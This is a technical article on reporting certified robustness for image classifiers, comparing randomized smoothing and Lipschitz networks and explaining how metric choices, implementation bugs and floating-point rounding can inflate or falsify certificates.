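A smoothed classifier has a fixed noise level σ, but many papers report the best result over several values of σ at each radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) has figures that show the difference. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for CAT-RS, a training method that treats easy and hard images differently.

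| σ | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Best at each radius | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

The bottom row combines results from three classifiers. A user who deploys only the classifier with σ = 0.5 gets results 14 points lower than that row at radius 0 and 8 points lower at radius 0.5, and gets no certificates at radius 2.0.

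Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the bottom row, because it shows what a training method can achieve when the radius is known in advance. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but a single row is the right description of a deployed classifier. Mixing the two can reverse a ranking. At a radius of 0.5, ordinary training on noisy images reaches 50.0% with its best σ, which is 13 points higher than CAT-RS at σ = 1, but CAT-RS is nearly nine points better when both use their best σ.

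The same caution applies to Lipschitz networks, since Hu and colleagues used a separate LipNeXt model for each radius on ImageNet.

### Average certified radius

Many smoothing papers also summarise a whole row in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certificate over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero:

ACR = (1/n) · (sum of C(xᵢ) over all images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

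The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the first section's invented test set of ten images, the certificates of the eight correctly classified images add up to 3.7, so the ACR is 0.37. Image 1 contributes almost a third of this. Raising its certificate from 1.2 to 2.2 would increase the ACR by 27% without changing certified accuracy at any radius up to 1.2.

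Smoothing makes this problem worse because the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises steeply as the vote share p_A approaches 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Raising another image's share from 0 to 76% adds the same amount, but only the second change corrects a wrong answer.

They also prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies. For a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1, they compare this constant classifier with one that returns the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The last row extends their calculation to the usual number of copies.

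| Noisy copies per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

As the sample grows, the ranking changes twice, and the classifier that gets half the images wrong ends with by far the higher score.

To test whether this matters for real networks, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the method reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.757 for CAT-RS and 0.562 for ordinary noise training. But its accuracy at radius 0 was 59.3%, compared with 68.7% for ordinary noise training.

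The method also raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 9.4% to 29.0%, which would help a user who needs that radius. Sun and colleagues accept that methods developed with ACR in mind have made real progress at large radii, but they object that the average hides losses on hard images. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted a model and claimed the best results, they found that seven based the claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

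One suggested alternative is to publish the distribution of vote shares over the test set, which depends less on the number of noisy copies. If one model has more images than another above every vote share between 50% and 100%, it is better for any number of copies.

### Why clean accuracy belongs beside the certified figure

An SVHN network from Yan and colleagues returned the same digit for every image and was right on 19.6% of the test set. No perturbation can change its output, so its robust accuracy is 19.6% at every radius. Its certified accuracy is also 19.6%, up to the largest radius provable with the number of noisy runs used.

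At large radii, a useless constant classifier can have a higher certified accuracy than a useful classifier. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier scores 10% at every radius. Sun and colleagues report that a network given ordinary noise training with σ = 1 had a certified accuracy of 6.0% at a radius of 2. Its accuracy of 51.5% at radius 0 shows that the network had learned to recognise images, which cannot be seen from the 6.0% alone.

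Clean accuracy can be compared with certified accuracy only if both are measured on the same classifier. For a smoothed classifier, clean accuracy is the accuracy of the majority vote over noisy copies of each clean input. BEiT-large, for example, has 88.6% clean accuracy on its own, but only 60.0% when smoothed behind a diffusion denoiser at σ = 1.

Abstentions also make "clean accuracy" ambiguous. One ViT-Tiny from Yan and colleagues predicted the right class for 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images, but its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 77.1%, and either figure could be reported as clean accuracy. For the 4% of images that make up the difference, the correct class ranked first, but its lead was too small to satisfy the certification inequality. A certified figure should count abstentions as failures, because leaving them out of the total would raise the score of a classifier that abstains on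 hard images.

### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

In an appendix to *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues favor deterministic certificates over smoothing, partly because smoothing can certify an image that has an adversarial example within the certified radius. They put the rate of such errors below 0.1% but consider even this unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee.

Because the usual failure probability of α = 0.001 applies to each image separately, the chance of at least one failure in a whole test set can be large:

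| Test images | Expected failures, at most | Chance of at least one, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The true rates of false certificates are probably much lower. In a failure, the sample overestimates the vote share, but the certificate is false only if the network's true radius is also smaller than the claimed one. For most networks, the true radius is larger than the radius provable from the vote share.

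A stricter guarantee also takes only moderately more computation, although Hu and colleagues write that higher confidence requires significantly more noisy images. To keep the chance of any failure among 10,000 images below 0.1%, α must fall from 0.001 to one in ten million. If all votes agree, the number of noisy images needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), so it rises by a factor of 7/3.

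Their second reason, that smoothing takes a lot of computation, is stronger. Most smoothing evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 test images, while Lipschitz papers can use the full test set.

Lipschitz and smoothing papers rarely report the same radii, which makes their results harder to compare. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz papers use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, while smoothing papers use multiples of 0.25. But a classifier's certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so a smoothed classifier's result at 0.5 is a lower bound on its result at 0.42. The table uses such bounds to compare the best LipNeXt results with those of the smoothed ViTs from the earlier section.

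| Dataset and radius | LipNeXt | Smoothed ViT | Result used for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.7% | at least 80.3% | FT-CADIS at 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 68.6% | at least 65.5% | Fine-tuned ViT behind a diffusion model at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 55.8% | at least 65.5% | Fine-tuned ViT behind a diffusion model at 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% | at least 73.6% | DMAE ViT-L at 0.5 |

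Smoothing is clearly ahead on ImageNet, even at the radius usual in Lipschitz papers, and on CIFAR-10 at 108/255. At the two smaller CIFAR-10 radii, neither approach is clearly ahead. The systems in the table also differ in size and training data, so the table compares complete systems rather than methods of proof.

### Certificates that are wrong

All these comparisons assume that the certificates are correct. For Lipschitz networks, stopping power iteration early makes certificates too large, while any error from Gram iteration makes them too small. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM and, after n rounds, takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

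For example, a matrix that keeps one number unchanged and multiplies another by 0.9 has a spectral norm of exactly 1. Here, power iteration starts from a vector with two equal entries.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

An error of 2% in one layer matters because the errors multiply across layers. In a network with 12 such layers, stopping power iteration after three rounds would make every certified radius 29% too large.

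Programming errors can do far more damage, and one caused the false MNIST certificates from the GloRo code. To expose it, Tobler and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves predictions essentially unchanged.

The GloRo code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. Once the weights are small enough, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length itself, and the estimated norm shrinks towards zero. Attacks at a radius of 1.58 succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the network's robust accuracy was at most 13.2%, although the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%.

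The same code had two more faults. If all class scores were equal, it certified the prediction at any radius, although such an image lies on the decision boundary. If a network's weights were extremely small, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0, so the code certified every prediction at any radius.

Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. On three normally trained networks, certified accuracy was only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points below the figures from the GloRo code. The faults therefore matter most when an untrusted party supplies the weights or the input. The replacement is slow, taking 17 minutes to compute the bounds for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

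### Rounding errors in the network

Even a correct certifier usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this assumption on the certifier proved correct in Dafny. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic (float16), they occurred at radii up to about 0.009.

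Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which rounds eight times more coarsely than float16. If the error grows in proportion, false certificates could occur at radii up to about 0.07, half of 36/255. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from much smaller networks, but it is a reason to state the arithmetic used for certification.

Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors that can outweigh the differences between class scores. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%, but 24 certified test images had adversarial examples within the certified radius of 0.3. Similar changes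 produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

His solution is to require the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus an upper bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. The check takes milliseconds per image and lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss is larger but extra measurements before deployment recover most of it. The current software covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it cannot yet check LipNeXt or a ViT.

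Smoothing has a different weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that rounding can reveal which image the noise was added to. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value a, it rounds the sum. A classifier can test whether a noisy value x could have come from a by computing (x − a) + a and checking whether the result is exactly x.

With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, this test succeeds on almost every noisy copy of a, so the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9. A pixel value of 0 is 0.82 away, within that radius, but the test succeeds on only 46% of its noisy copies, so the majority vote changes. The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noise around two nearby images, but in floating-point arithmetic the two sets of possible noisy images can be almost entirely separate.

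Voráček and Hein used the same trick to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. It had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could hide such a classifier in a normal network to deceive an auditor who uses a known test set.

They also provide a sound procedure that assumes only a source of fair coin flips and, on ordinary image files, is about as fast as the usual one. The two procedures gave nearly the same certificates on the normally trained classifiers they tested, so rounding probably has little effect on published smoothing results for networks trained in good faith.

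### What a report should state

- The radius, with the image resolution and pixel scale on which it is measured.
- The number of test images and classes, how the images were selected, and whether abstentions and wrong predictions count as failures.
- The clean accuracy of the same classifier, under the same noise if it is smoothed.
- For smoothing: σ for every figure, the number of noisy copies, the failure probability, and the formula that turns votes into a radius.
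- For Lipschitz networks: the value of L, the training radius, the method used to bound each layer from above, and the numerical precision.
- The number of parameters and all additional training data, including pretraining and generated images.
- Accuracy under a strong attack at the same radius. If it is lower than the certified accuracy on the same images, at least one certificate is false.
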